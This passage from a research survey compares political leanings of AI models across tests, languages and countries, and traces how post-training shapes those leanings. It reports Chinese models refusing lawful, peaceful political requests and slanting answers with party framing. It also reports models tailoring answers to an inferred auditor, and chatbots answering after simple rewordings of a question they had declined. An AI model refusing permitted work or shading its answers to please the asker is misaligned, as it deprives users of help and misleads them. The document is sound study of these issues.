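| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% | 63 |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% | 43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% | 7 |

DeepSeek is the open-weight developer in this comparison. Belshaw, in *So apparently I should be using ChatGPT*, quotes The Economist's description of DeepSeek's models as free to download, inspect and modify. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was almost as one-sided as GPT-5.5. The gap was three questions out of 30, and a second reader might well have coded three answers differently.

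A single left-right score can mislead, as the last column shows. Grok and Gemini have the same balance, but Gemini nearly always gave both sides, while Grok took a side on 73% of the questions, and those answers split fairly evenly between left and right. A user who asks Grok one question will therefore probably get only one side's case. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Grok gave only the right-leaning position on transgender rights, which matches Elon Musk's public stance.

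The 30-word limit makes this a severe test, because a model that would normally spend a paragraph on each side has to compress both into a sentence or two, or drop one. Gemini fit both sides into its answers on 28 of 30 questions, so it is possible, but the results probably overstate how one-sided the other models' longer answers are. This is consistent with OpenAI's October 2025 report, noted in *EconEvals*, that its GPT-5 models showed less political bias than their predecessors. GPT-5.5 may well do better than older models by OpenAI's measure and still drop the conservative argument when it has only 30 words.

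The Decoder objects to counting two-sided answers as balanced, arguing that some right-leaning positions among the topics conflict with scientific consensus or human rights and that presenting them as equals would distort the facts. When asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini gave an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. This made it the most balanced model on the question under the Post's coding. On the death penalty, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued only for abolition, although most Americans have supported the penalty for decades. The coding seems better suited to questions like this one, where people disagree about values.

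DeepSeek's result is hard to reconcile with the 2025 finding that readers considered its models close to neutral. The newer model may lean further from neutral, the short format may have left too little room for counterarguments, or the American readers may have been more lenient than the Post's reporter. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, researchers could partly resolve the discrepancy by giving the Post's questions to the 2025 models.

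### Which candidates models recommend

Shortly before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the research and design studio Convovo asked two closed models, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, whom to vote for in nearly 500 races. Convovo, which is led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, told the models to give a single name without hedging. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, GPT recommended the Democrat in 97%, and the two chose the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races.

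Local politics made only a modest difference. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

Both models searched the web before answering. Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. GPT relied more on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, and it sometimes looked up the Democrat but not the Republican. GPT searched more for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched more for their positions on immigration, taxes and crime.

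Parikh then repeated 30 races with web search turned off and the candidates' names supplied. GPT chose the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one, and declined to choose in the other five. Grok declined in 27 races and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights, while Grok's comes from its search terms and sources.

That is plausible for GPT, but Grok's case is more complicated. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats* reports that every request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither read nor remove. If this hidden text was the same in both tests, it can't have produced the Republican choices by itself, but it could have contained instructions for how Grok should search.

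Grok also does not always favor conservative sources. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced the sources five models used when voters asked about the Senate races and found that Grok drew heavily on the New York Times. An earlier version, Grok 4.1 Fast, also split its recommendations almost evenly between the parties when it had to match voters to a party. The 92% figure comes from asking one model, with one search system, a single very blunt question.

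OpenAI replied that the API test doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The consumer versions of both chatbots declined the same direct question, though Parikh found that simple rewordings got them to answer. Evidence from real accounts mostly supports OpenAI. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026), from Princeton University, describes an audit in which 167 people in five closely contested states asked ChatGPT whom they should have voted for, given a priority such as the cost of childcare. ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, or 5.5%, compared with 2 of 576 before the election. Most of the answers that named one favoured Democrats, which is consistent with the direction of the API result. Forcing a model to choose seems to show which side it would favour, but not how often it will give users such advice.

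### How far closed models differ from one another

An average across closed models can hide large differences between them. If Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol were the only closed models in a study, they would together have recommended Republicans in just under half of their answers, and closed models would look almost perfectly balanced. An open-weight model that split its recommendations evenly would closely match that average while behaving like neither of them.

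The table uses the Post's results for a more realistic check. It compares DeepSeek V4 Pro, which gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers, with different subsets of the four closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google.

| Closed models in the comparison | Their average | DeepSeek's difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 only | 80% | 10 points lower |
| All except Gemini | 54% | 16 points higher |
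| All four | 42.5% | 27.5 points higher |
| All except GPT-5.5 | 30% | 40 points higher |
| Gemini only | 7% | 63 points higher |

The open-weight model was slightly less one-sided than ChatGPT's model but ten times as one-sided as Gemini, so the result depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Even the average of all four closed models depends heavily on including Gemini.

The developer seems to matter more consistently. Google's models were the least slanted, or the most even-handed, in the readers' judgments, Anthropic's test and the Post's test. OpenAI's models did worse than the other closed models named in each of these results, except in the late-2025 repeat, where Grok did worse. One would expect this if companies' decisions about how their products should discuss politics carry over from one version to the next.

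Open-weight models also differ from one another. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) used fixed-choice questions and found that answers shift with who seems to be asking. Of the six models it placed on the Political Compass, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tied as the furthest left. Llama 4 Maverick was the closest to the centre, although it had handled opposed requests worst in free-text answers.

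The number of companies a study needs also depends on how much their models vary. The four closed models' shares of one-sided left-leaning answers have a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. If open-weight models varied as much, a researcher would need about 16 independent developers of each kind for a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of 30 points, and more than 60 of each for a gap of 15. Four companies are too few to estimate the spread precisely, but even if it were half as large, detecting a 15-point gap would take about 16 developers of each kind. The Post and Anthropic each tested one developer known for open weights.

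## Cultural values and national viewpoints

People in different countries disagree about religion, family, democracy and each other's governments, and a model's answers can be closer to one country's views than another's.

Open-weight and proprietary models tend to come from different countries, so in any comparison of the two, an apparent effect of openness can be an effect of nationality. The best-known proprietary models are American. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as the leader of a group of capable Chinese open-weight models, and Meinhardt and Nong's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes widespread global adoption of such models.

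### Matching models with countries

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compiled GlobalOpinionQA for *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. It has 2,556 multiple-choice poll questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. One question is whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce. As with OpinionQA, they compared the model's probabilities for the options with people's answers, but they did so country by country.

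Their score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. If P is the model's distribution, Q the country's and M the average of the two, the distance is

√[½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)].

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Unlike the Wasserstein distance used with OpinionQA, it ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country strongly agrees with a statement, a model that always answers "agree" and a model that always answers "strongly disagree" both get a similarity score of 0. With four options, the Wasserstein version would give them 0.67 and 0. Scores from the two measures are therefore not comparable.

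Durmus and colleagues tested one Anthropic model. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The researchers suggest this is because its training text was mostly English and its human feedback came mainly from North Americans. The model's answers also varied too little. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

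Asking the model how someone from a particular country would respond moved its answers closer to those of people in that country, but the answers sometimes reflected stereotypes. About 31% of both Americans and Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave this answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked to answer as a Russian. It almost never answered "acceptable" as a Russian, although 42% of Russians do.

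In 2025, Liu, Kaneko and Chu compared eight models with 66 countries on 144 World Values Survey questions. Five had open weights (Aya 23, Llama 3, Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) and three were closed (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5). The models produced percentages for each option, and the researchers used the Wasserstein version of the score. GPT-5 had the best average, 0.862, with Llama 3, Qwen2.5, GPT-4 and both DeepSeek models close behind. The open Aya 23 and the closed GPT-3.5 did worst.

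DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) best, and Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788) worst. Its pattern across countries resembled GPT-4's, and it was not especially close to China. Some countries are easier to match because their people's answers are near the world average, so Liu, Kaneko and Chu scored that average against each country too. R1 matched the United States about as well as the world average did, and it matched some other rich countries better than the average did. It did worse than the average for most countries, including Chile, despite its high raw score there.

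The paper gives each model's scores for China and Germany, which allow a rough comparison by access and by origin:

| Average for | China, asked in English | China, asked in Chinese | Germany, asked in English | Germany, asked in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.840 | 0.863 |
| Three closed models | 0.811 | 0.837 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Three Chinese models (all open) | 0.813 | 0.847 | 0.845 | 0.874 |
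| Five other models | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.838 | 0.853 |

Open and closed models score nearly the same throughout. The Chinese models match Chinese opinion slightly better than the other models when asked in Chinese, but they also match German opinion better when asked in German. This seems to reflect skill at estimating polls more than a Chinese outlook. When asked in English, all eight models are closer to German opinion than to Chinese opinion.

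### The language of the question

Durmus and colleagues also translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but the model's answers did not become most similar to those of people in countries where these languages are spoken. When asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that switching from English to the local language brought models' answers closer to the country's real answers in over 82% of 240 cases. The cases combine eight models, ten countries and three kinds of prompt: a plain one, one telling the model to answer as someone from the country, and one that also gave five examples of the country's real answers.

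The two results conflict less than they appear to because the studies used different tests. Durmus and colleagues tested whether the answers became closest to those of the speakers' own country, whereas Liu, Kaneko and Chu counted any improvement, which chance alone would produce about half the time. The gains in the second study were also small. With the plain prompt, changing the language raised the average match from 0.812 to 0.837 for China and from 0.841 to 0.861 for Germany. The improvement was statistically significant for three of the eight models on China and four on Germany, and GPT-5's match with Germany fell slightly. Giving the model five real Chinese answers, in English, raised the average for China to 0.860, a larger gain than changing the language produced.

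Durmus and colleagues had the model translate the questions, then checked the translations with native speakers, while Liu, Kaneko and Chu used the survey's own versions. Asking for percentages in Chinese probably also suggests to the model that they should describe Chinese people. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model predicting Chinese poll results better, rather than from a change in the opinions it would express to a Chinese user.

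### Descriptions of political figures

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, without asking for the models' opinions. Each model wrote in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. The researchers then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". *Prompt Governance?* (2026) lists a later version of the study, published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026.

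A model is unlikely to refuse to describe someone. The method's weakness is that each model graded its own text. If one model rates a description "neutral" and another would rate the same words "positive", the scores differ even though the descriptions don't. Using one model to grade everything would have removed this problem but introduced that model's own slant into the scores.

To compare the models, Buyl and colleagues labelled the figures with 61 tags, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each tag. They subtracted the overall average for each language or region, so the results show relative preferences, and a region whose models rate every figure highly does not stand out.

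The models' ratings of political figures varied with both the prompt language and the region the model came from. Prompts in English, French and Spanish gave similar results, relatively favourable to figures associated with equality, human rights and minority groups. Prompts in Chinese produced a more pro-China pattern, and prompts in Russian a more critical view of the West. Western models rated figures associated with equality and human rights relatively highly, while models from Arab countries rated them relatively low. Ratings differed most between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while the figures the Chinese models rated more favourably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

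The regional results support the paper's title, but the results within the United States are harder to reconcile with it. As one might expect, Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures with progressive values, and xAI's Grok to figures associated with national sovereignty. But the models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini, whereas most people would group those companies differently. The researchers did not measure the creators' beliefs and say they did not try to identify the causes of the differences.

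Access and country are also closely linked in this list of models. Twelve of the 19 had published weights, but only two of those twelve were American, both versions of Llama. Four of the seven closed models were American. Comparing the averages for open and closed models in these data would therefore largely compare the rest of the world with the United States.

### Democratic and authoritarian leaders

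In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to evaluate the leaders of 197 countries. They adapted 39 questions from opinion surveys, such as whether the model approves of a leader's handling of the economy, and scaled the answers from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable). They classed each leader as democratic or authoritarian using a standard academic index of political regimes. The gap in this table is the average score for democratic leaders minus the average for authoritarian ones.

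| Model | Weights when tested | Authoritarian leaders, English | Authoritarian leaders, Mandarin | Gap, English | Gap, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Grok 3 Beta | Closed | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
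| DeepSeek V3 | Open | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-235B | Open | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Ministral-8B | Open | −0.21 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

All eight models preferred democratic leaders in both languages, and all were more favourable to authoritarian leaders in Mandarin. Part of this increase is a general rise in approval, since six of the eight also scored democratic leaders higher in Mandarin. The gap between democratic and authoritarian leaders' scores is therefore the better measure. In Mandarin, it narrowed for six models and grew very slightly for Gemini and Grok.

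In English, the average gap was about the same for open and closed models (0.18 and 0.17). In Mandarin, it fell to 0.07 for the open models but only to 0.15 for the closed ones. These results don't show that openness caused the difference, because two of the four open models are Chinese and a third, Ministral, is very small. Claude and Grok also refused so often that the researchers consider their scores less informative.

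The same study gave the models the F-scale, a 30-statement questionnaire from 1950 that measures authoritarian attitudes from 1 to 6. All eight models scored higher in Mandarin than in English. Llama 4 had the highest score, 3.86, which is above the scale's midpoint of 3.5. The increase was statistically significant for Llama, Claude, GPT-4o and Ministral, but not for either Chinese model. When asked to name role models for 222 nationalities, the models often chose politicians. On average, 36% of the politicians they named in English were authoritarian, compared with 42% in Mandarin. This is weaker evidence of approval, since models seem to treat "role model" as meaning "important historical figure".

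So the shift in Mandarin also occurs in American models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, likewise reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, conclude that government control of the media affects models through their training data, an effect that would extend to American models.

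### Chinese models on topics sensitive in China

Chinese developers also work under direct legal restrictions. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that undermines national unity, among other things. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested nine models on 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually asking each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

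The difference was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution or weak technology cannot explain all of it. ChatGLM, which refused least often of the Chinese models, was released before the rules took effect. This suggests that regulation may affect refusals, though Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its lower rate.

Chinese models can also give wrong answers. DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. Gaps in the training data could explain an error like this, but they don't explain every failure. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that GLM-Z1 gave detailed, accurate answers to 32 sensitive questions in English, but refused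 the ones about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship when asked in Chinese.

Reviewers in that study also read four models' answers to the 32 questions in Chinese. Qwen used Communist Party framing in 94% of its answers. DeepSeek did so in 78%, and 34% of its answers contained factual errors. GLM answered 88% of the questions accurately and refused the other 12%. Counting only refusals would make GLM look more restricted than Qwen, which answered every question, even though users learned far more from GLM.

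In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with. It agreed with about 26% in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek's R1-0528, but 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI calls this a censorship score, but a model that simply refused to answer would presumably agree with no talking points and so look uncensored.

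According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, an earlier evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) lists the American models as three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. CAISI is part of a government that competes with China over AI, which is a reason to check its choice of narratives, but the academic studies have broadly similar findings.

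Refusals also depend on which country a request concerns. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, changing only the names of the cities and the government. In English, four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in other real countries and 28.5% of those set in invented places. Kimi offered a plan for organising a petition in Canada but refused to help with the same petition in China. Four American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in other countries.

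The models refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the activity supported the government. In Chinese, the difference between requests about China and about other countries shrank from 62 points to about 20, partly because the models deflected in 23% of their Chinese answers and 2% of their English ones, for example by directing the user to official channels.

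Chinese models can lean left on American questions and still refuse more requests when they involve criticism of China, so a left-right score based on abortion and taxes doesn't predict what DeepSeek will write about Taiwan. DeepSeek V4 Pro leaned left in the Washington Post's test, but in *InfoOps Bench* (2026) it complied with requests involving claims critical of China 55 percentage points less often than with benign requests. For the smaller V4 Flash, compliance fell from 96% to 18%. Ten of the 19 models in that test showed a drop of less than 10 points, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the requests involving claims critical of China than with the benign ones.

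### What stays in the downloaded model

Some of these restrictions come from a company's service rather than the model's weights. Kimi K3's compliance in *InfoOps Bench* was 64 points lower for claims critical of China, but Moonshot's API blocked 55 of those 200 requests (27.5%) before the model could answer. Even if the model would have complied with every blocked request, the gap would still have been at least 36 points, so the filter can explain less than half of it.

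Other studies mix the behavior of the model with that of the service. Pan and Xu queried the models through APIs, and in manual tests they also found services that deleted whole conversations. Liu, Yu and colleagues counted blocks by Qwen's platform as refusals and acknowledge that they can't separate the model from the service. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* also examines how models represent political topics internally, which requires access to the weights, so the party framing it found in Qwen and DeepSeek is probably in the downloadable models themselves.

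A newsroom that runs Qwen on its own machines would avoid the platform's blocks but probably keep the framing, at least in Chinese. The framing could be worse for readers than a visible block, because they may not notice that a summary is slanted. Putting the same questions to Kimi's downloaded weights and to Moonshot's service would show much more precisely how much the weights and the service each contribute.

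### Open and closed models from the same country

None of these studies set out to separate openness from country of origin, but several tested open and closed models from the same country, so their results can be rearranged to make the comparison. As before, the leader gap is the preference for democratic over authoritarian leaders.

| Measure | American, open | American, closed | Chinese, open | Chinese, closed |
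|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on Chinese politics, in Chinese (Pan and Xu) | 2.8% or less | 2.8% or less | 10% to 60% | 32% |
| Match with Chinese opinion, in Chinese (Liu, Kaneko and Chu) | 0.83 | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.84 to 0.85 | Not tested |
| Leader gap, in English (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues) | 0.15 | 0.14 to 0.24 | 0.18 and 0.19 | Not tested |
| Leader gap, in Mandarin (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues) | 0.07 | 0.10 to 0.25 | 0.05 and 0.12 | Not tested |

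The first row is the most useful because it has models of all four kinds. Llama 2 and the GPT models hardly ever refused, while the closed Ernie Bot's refusal rate was in the middle of the range for the open-weight BaiChuan, ChatGLM and DeepSeek. Refusal rates thus differed greatly by country but not visibly by openness. However, Ernie Bot is only one model, and most of the models in the row date from 2023.

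The last row contains the only sign that openness may have an effect. Llama 4 distinguished less between democratic and authoritarian leaders in Mandarin than any of the four closed American models, although it was level with most of them in English. Llama 4 was the only open American model in the study, so the difference could just as easily come from something specific to Meta as from openness.

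Buyl and colleagues' comparisons within countries don't show a consistent effect of openness either. In China, Alibaba's open Qwen was more favourable than Baidu's closed model to figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model was more favourable to those associated with central planning. The researchers suggest that Baidu builds for the domestic market and Alibaba for an international one. In the United States, the open Llama models and the closed Gemini leaned the same way.

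Liu, Yu and colleagues tested a separate group of open-weight models, which refused 37% of requests about China and 22% of those about other countries. But the group contained one small American model and one small Chinese one, and the published figures combine them. CAISI could have run a better test, since it included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss when it compared Kimi's abilities with those of other models. But the only American model in its published comparison of party talking points is the closed GPT-5.

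## Where in training an open model's leaning arises

If open and closed models differ in leaning, the difference has to come from how companies train them. Developers of open-weight models often release both the base version and the chat version, so researchers can compare the two to see what post-training added. Companies with closed models usually offer only the post-trained version.

### Base models near the centre

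Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models and five base models. The chat models, a mix of open and closed, averaged −3.69 on the economic axis of the Political Compass and −4.19 on the social axis, which is clearly left-libertarian. The base models, from the closed GPT-3 and open-weight Llama 2 families, scored close to the centre on most of the tests, about where random answers would have put them.

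These models are obsolete, and the base-model result was doubtful even at the time. On average, 42% of the base models' replies contained no usable answer, compared with 11% for the chat models, although the prompts pushed them to choose an option. Rozado used GPT-3.5 to match each reply to one of the test's options. In samples of replies, its matches agreed with Rozado's own reading 93% of the time for chat models but only 56% for base models, so many of the base models' recorded answers are probably wrong.

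Incoherent answers pull a model's score towards the centre, whatever its leaning. Suppose a test scores each left-wing answer −1 and each right-wing answer +1, and 80% of a model's coherent answers are left-wing. If all its answers were coherent, it would average −0.6. If only a quarter were coherent and the rest were coin flips, it would average −0.15. A model with no leaning could easily get the same score.

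In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave numbered survey options to three newer open-weight base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. In every set of questions, each model picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time. Picking the first option this often would give a score of about zero on the Compass's economic axis, as answering at random would. They decided not to interpret these answers as values, which seems right.

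### Base models writing freely

Base models are better at continuing a text than at filling in a questionnaire, so free text is a fairer test. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) compared 20 chat models with six base models on four measures, three of which used free text. One counted two-word phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress use unusually often. A second used GPT-4o-mini to classify policy recommendations as left, centrist or right, and a third used it to rate how positively the models wrote about 290 public figures. The base models leaned mildly left on all three. On the fourth measure, a set of political orientation tests, they again scored near the centre.

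In *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, Rozado gives figures for both kinds of model. GPT-4o-mini rated the models' texts from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive).

| Subject of the text | Base models: left, right | Gap | Chat models: left, right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European parties | +0.09, −0.04 | 0.13 | +0.71, +0.15 | 0.56 |
| Mainstream ideologies | +0.21, −0.06 | 0.27 | +0.79, +0.24 | 0.55 |
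| Far left and far right | −0.18, −0.46 | 0.28 | +0.06, −0.77 | 0.83 |

The chat models wrote more positively than the base models about nearly everything, including right-wing parties, but the increase was larger for the left. They wrote more negatively only about the far right.

Rozado acknowledges that some of the growth in the gap could still be an artefact, because incoherent text probably tends to get a neutral rating. If 42% of the base models' texts were incoherent and scored zero, the gaps in their coherent texts would be about 0.22, 0.47 and 0.48. Post-training would then have added very little for mainstream ideologies but still about 0.34 for parties and 0.35 for the far left and far right. The 42% figure is a rough guess borrowed from the earlier study. The calculation suggests that pretraining supplies part of the leaning and post-training adds to it, but nobody has measured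 the proportions well.

The source of the base models' mild lean is also unclear. Rozado considers Wikipedia, journalism and academic writing as possible sources, but notes that they make up only a small part of the text in open models with known training data. A reader commenting on Rozado's European analysis suggested that people who write policy recommendations mostly want governments to do more, so a base model that continues such a document will tend to sound left-wing.

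Rozado combined the four measures to rank the 20 chat models from least to most slanted. The 11 open-weight models ranked 9.1 on average and the nine closed ones 12.2, a difference that chance would produce about one time in four. Two of the open-weight models, Mistral's own chat version of Mixtral 8x7B and a version by Nous Research, share a base model but ranked 7th and 18th. Differences in post-training therefore separated them by 11 places, while the average gap between open and closed models was about three. Google's closed Gemini 1.5 models came last, but later versions of Gemini did best in most of the free-text tests described earlier, so a company's position can also change quickly.

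### How ratings become training pressure

Preference training comes after instruction training, the stage that uses example answers. In its classic form, it has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score.
3. The chat model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

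The reward model learns scores r such that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If raters choose the left-leaning answer 62% of the time when everything else is equal, the reward model learns to score it about 0.5 higher. In the last step, developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The ideal end point of that training gives each answer a probability proportional to

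(starting probability) × exp(r / β).

With a penalty of β = 0.5, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the left-leaning answer by 2.7. A model that began with an even split would then give that answer 73% of the time. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, it would do so more than 99% of the time, so a modest preference among raters can produce a very one-sided model.

The result also depends on how often the model gave the left-leaning answer before this training, which is determined by instruction training. If it gave that answer only 2% of the time, the same advantage at β = 0.5 would raise the rate to about 5%.

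### Reward models that favour left-leaning statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three existing open reward models trained on human preferences. They used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

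The preference varied by topic. Summing the coefficients in the published regression gives the left-leaning statement a 1.37-point advantage on climate change, in the reward models' own units, and the right-leaning statement a 0.13-point advantage on taxation.

In a second experiment, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They started from base models of three sizes and used four collections of facts, such as school science questions, after removing the small amount of political content they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher. No rater had expressed a political preference, so this result makes raters' politics, the obvious explanation for the leaning, less convincing.

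Fulay and colleagues also checked whether the true statements shared a writing style with the left-leaning ones. A simple model based only on short word sequences showed a matching pattern for just one of the four collections, so style does not explain most of the result. Communications of the ACM's *Identifying Political Bias in AI* suggests instead that the underlying models may already associate truth with certain political positions. If so, some of the lean in a reward model comes from pretraining, and hiring a politically balanced group of raters would not remove it.

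One weakness is that GPT-3.5 wrote the statements for both sides, and its right-leaning statements were less distinctly partisan. When the researchers asked a small Google model to classify the statements, it gave the correct label an average probability of 0.81 for the left-leaning ones and 0.65 for the right-leaning ones. If GPT-3.5 also wrote the left's case more persuasively, the reward models may partly have been scoring quality. The study also tested only reward models, so it does not show how much training a chat model with one would shift the chat model's leaning.

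### Instruction training sets the starting stance

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed base versions of the open-weight models Llama 3 and Qwen 3 through both stages of post-training, saving copies along the way. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, and GPT-4o classified each reply as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral.

Instruction training changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. The smaller Llama became 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration when trained on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot, and its neutrality was close to its peak after 9% of the training. When trained instead on Alpaca, a set of machine-written task examples, it became 15 points more supportive of immigration and hardly more neutral. These shifts resembled the stances in the examples, as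 about 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca answers were supportive. Developers use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, not politics.

Preference training usually had less effect than instruction training. Bhatia and colleagues tested three preference training methods on two popular datasets and concluded that they rarely changed the values set by instruction training. This slightly overstates their results, because with one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, support rose in all nine combinations of topic and method, by between 1 and 27 points. The largest increases, on climate change, exceed the effect of Alpaca on immigration.

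The effects were mostly small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same side and differ in length, tone or style. If both answers are equally neutral, a reward model's political tilt has little effect on which one it prefers. Bhatia and colleagues built pairs whose answers took opposite sides and marked the supportive answer as better. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not use a separate reward model, raised support for immigration by 53 points. The classic method, which does use one, barely changed it, probably because that method penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.

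### Planting an imbalance and trying to remove it

In an October 2026 study, Liu, Xu and colleagues controlled the opinions in the training data. They took OpinionQA questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans chose answers on opposite sides of the scale, and reworded each question 25 times. They trained the three base models on mixtures with 0% to 100% Democratic answers, in ten-point steps, and repeated this for pairs of educational and religious groups.

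Their agreement score is the number of a model's answers that match the first group's majority, divided by the number that match either group's majority. If a model trained on 70% Democratic answers gives the Democratic answer 85% of the time by this measure, it has amplified the imbalance by 15 points. Every model first trained on example answers, and some then went through DPO, a reward-based method called GRPO, or both. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training reinforces those that score above the average for that set.

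The averages below cover all three models and all three pairs of groups. The last column comes from a separate experiment on removing a party preference. It shows how many of the 11 starting versions of each model no mixture in the final stage could return to an even balance.

| Training stages | Amplification, questions covered in training | Amplification, new questions | Never balanced (Llama, Qwen, OLMo) |
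|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | +15.4 | −5.0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Examples, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 | at most 2 each |
| Examples, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 | at most 2 each |
| Examples, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 | 4, 5, 8 |
| Examples, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 | 3, 7, 0 |

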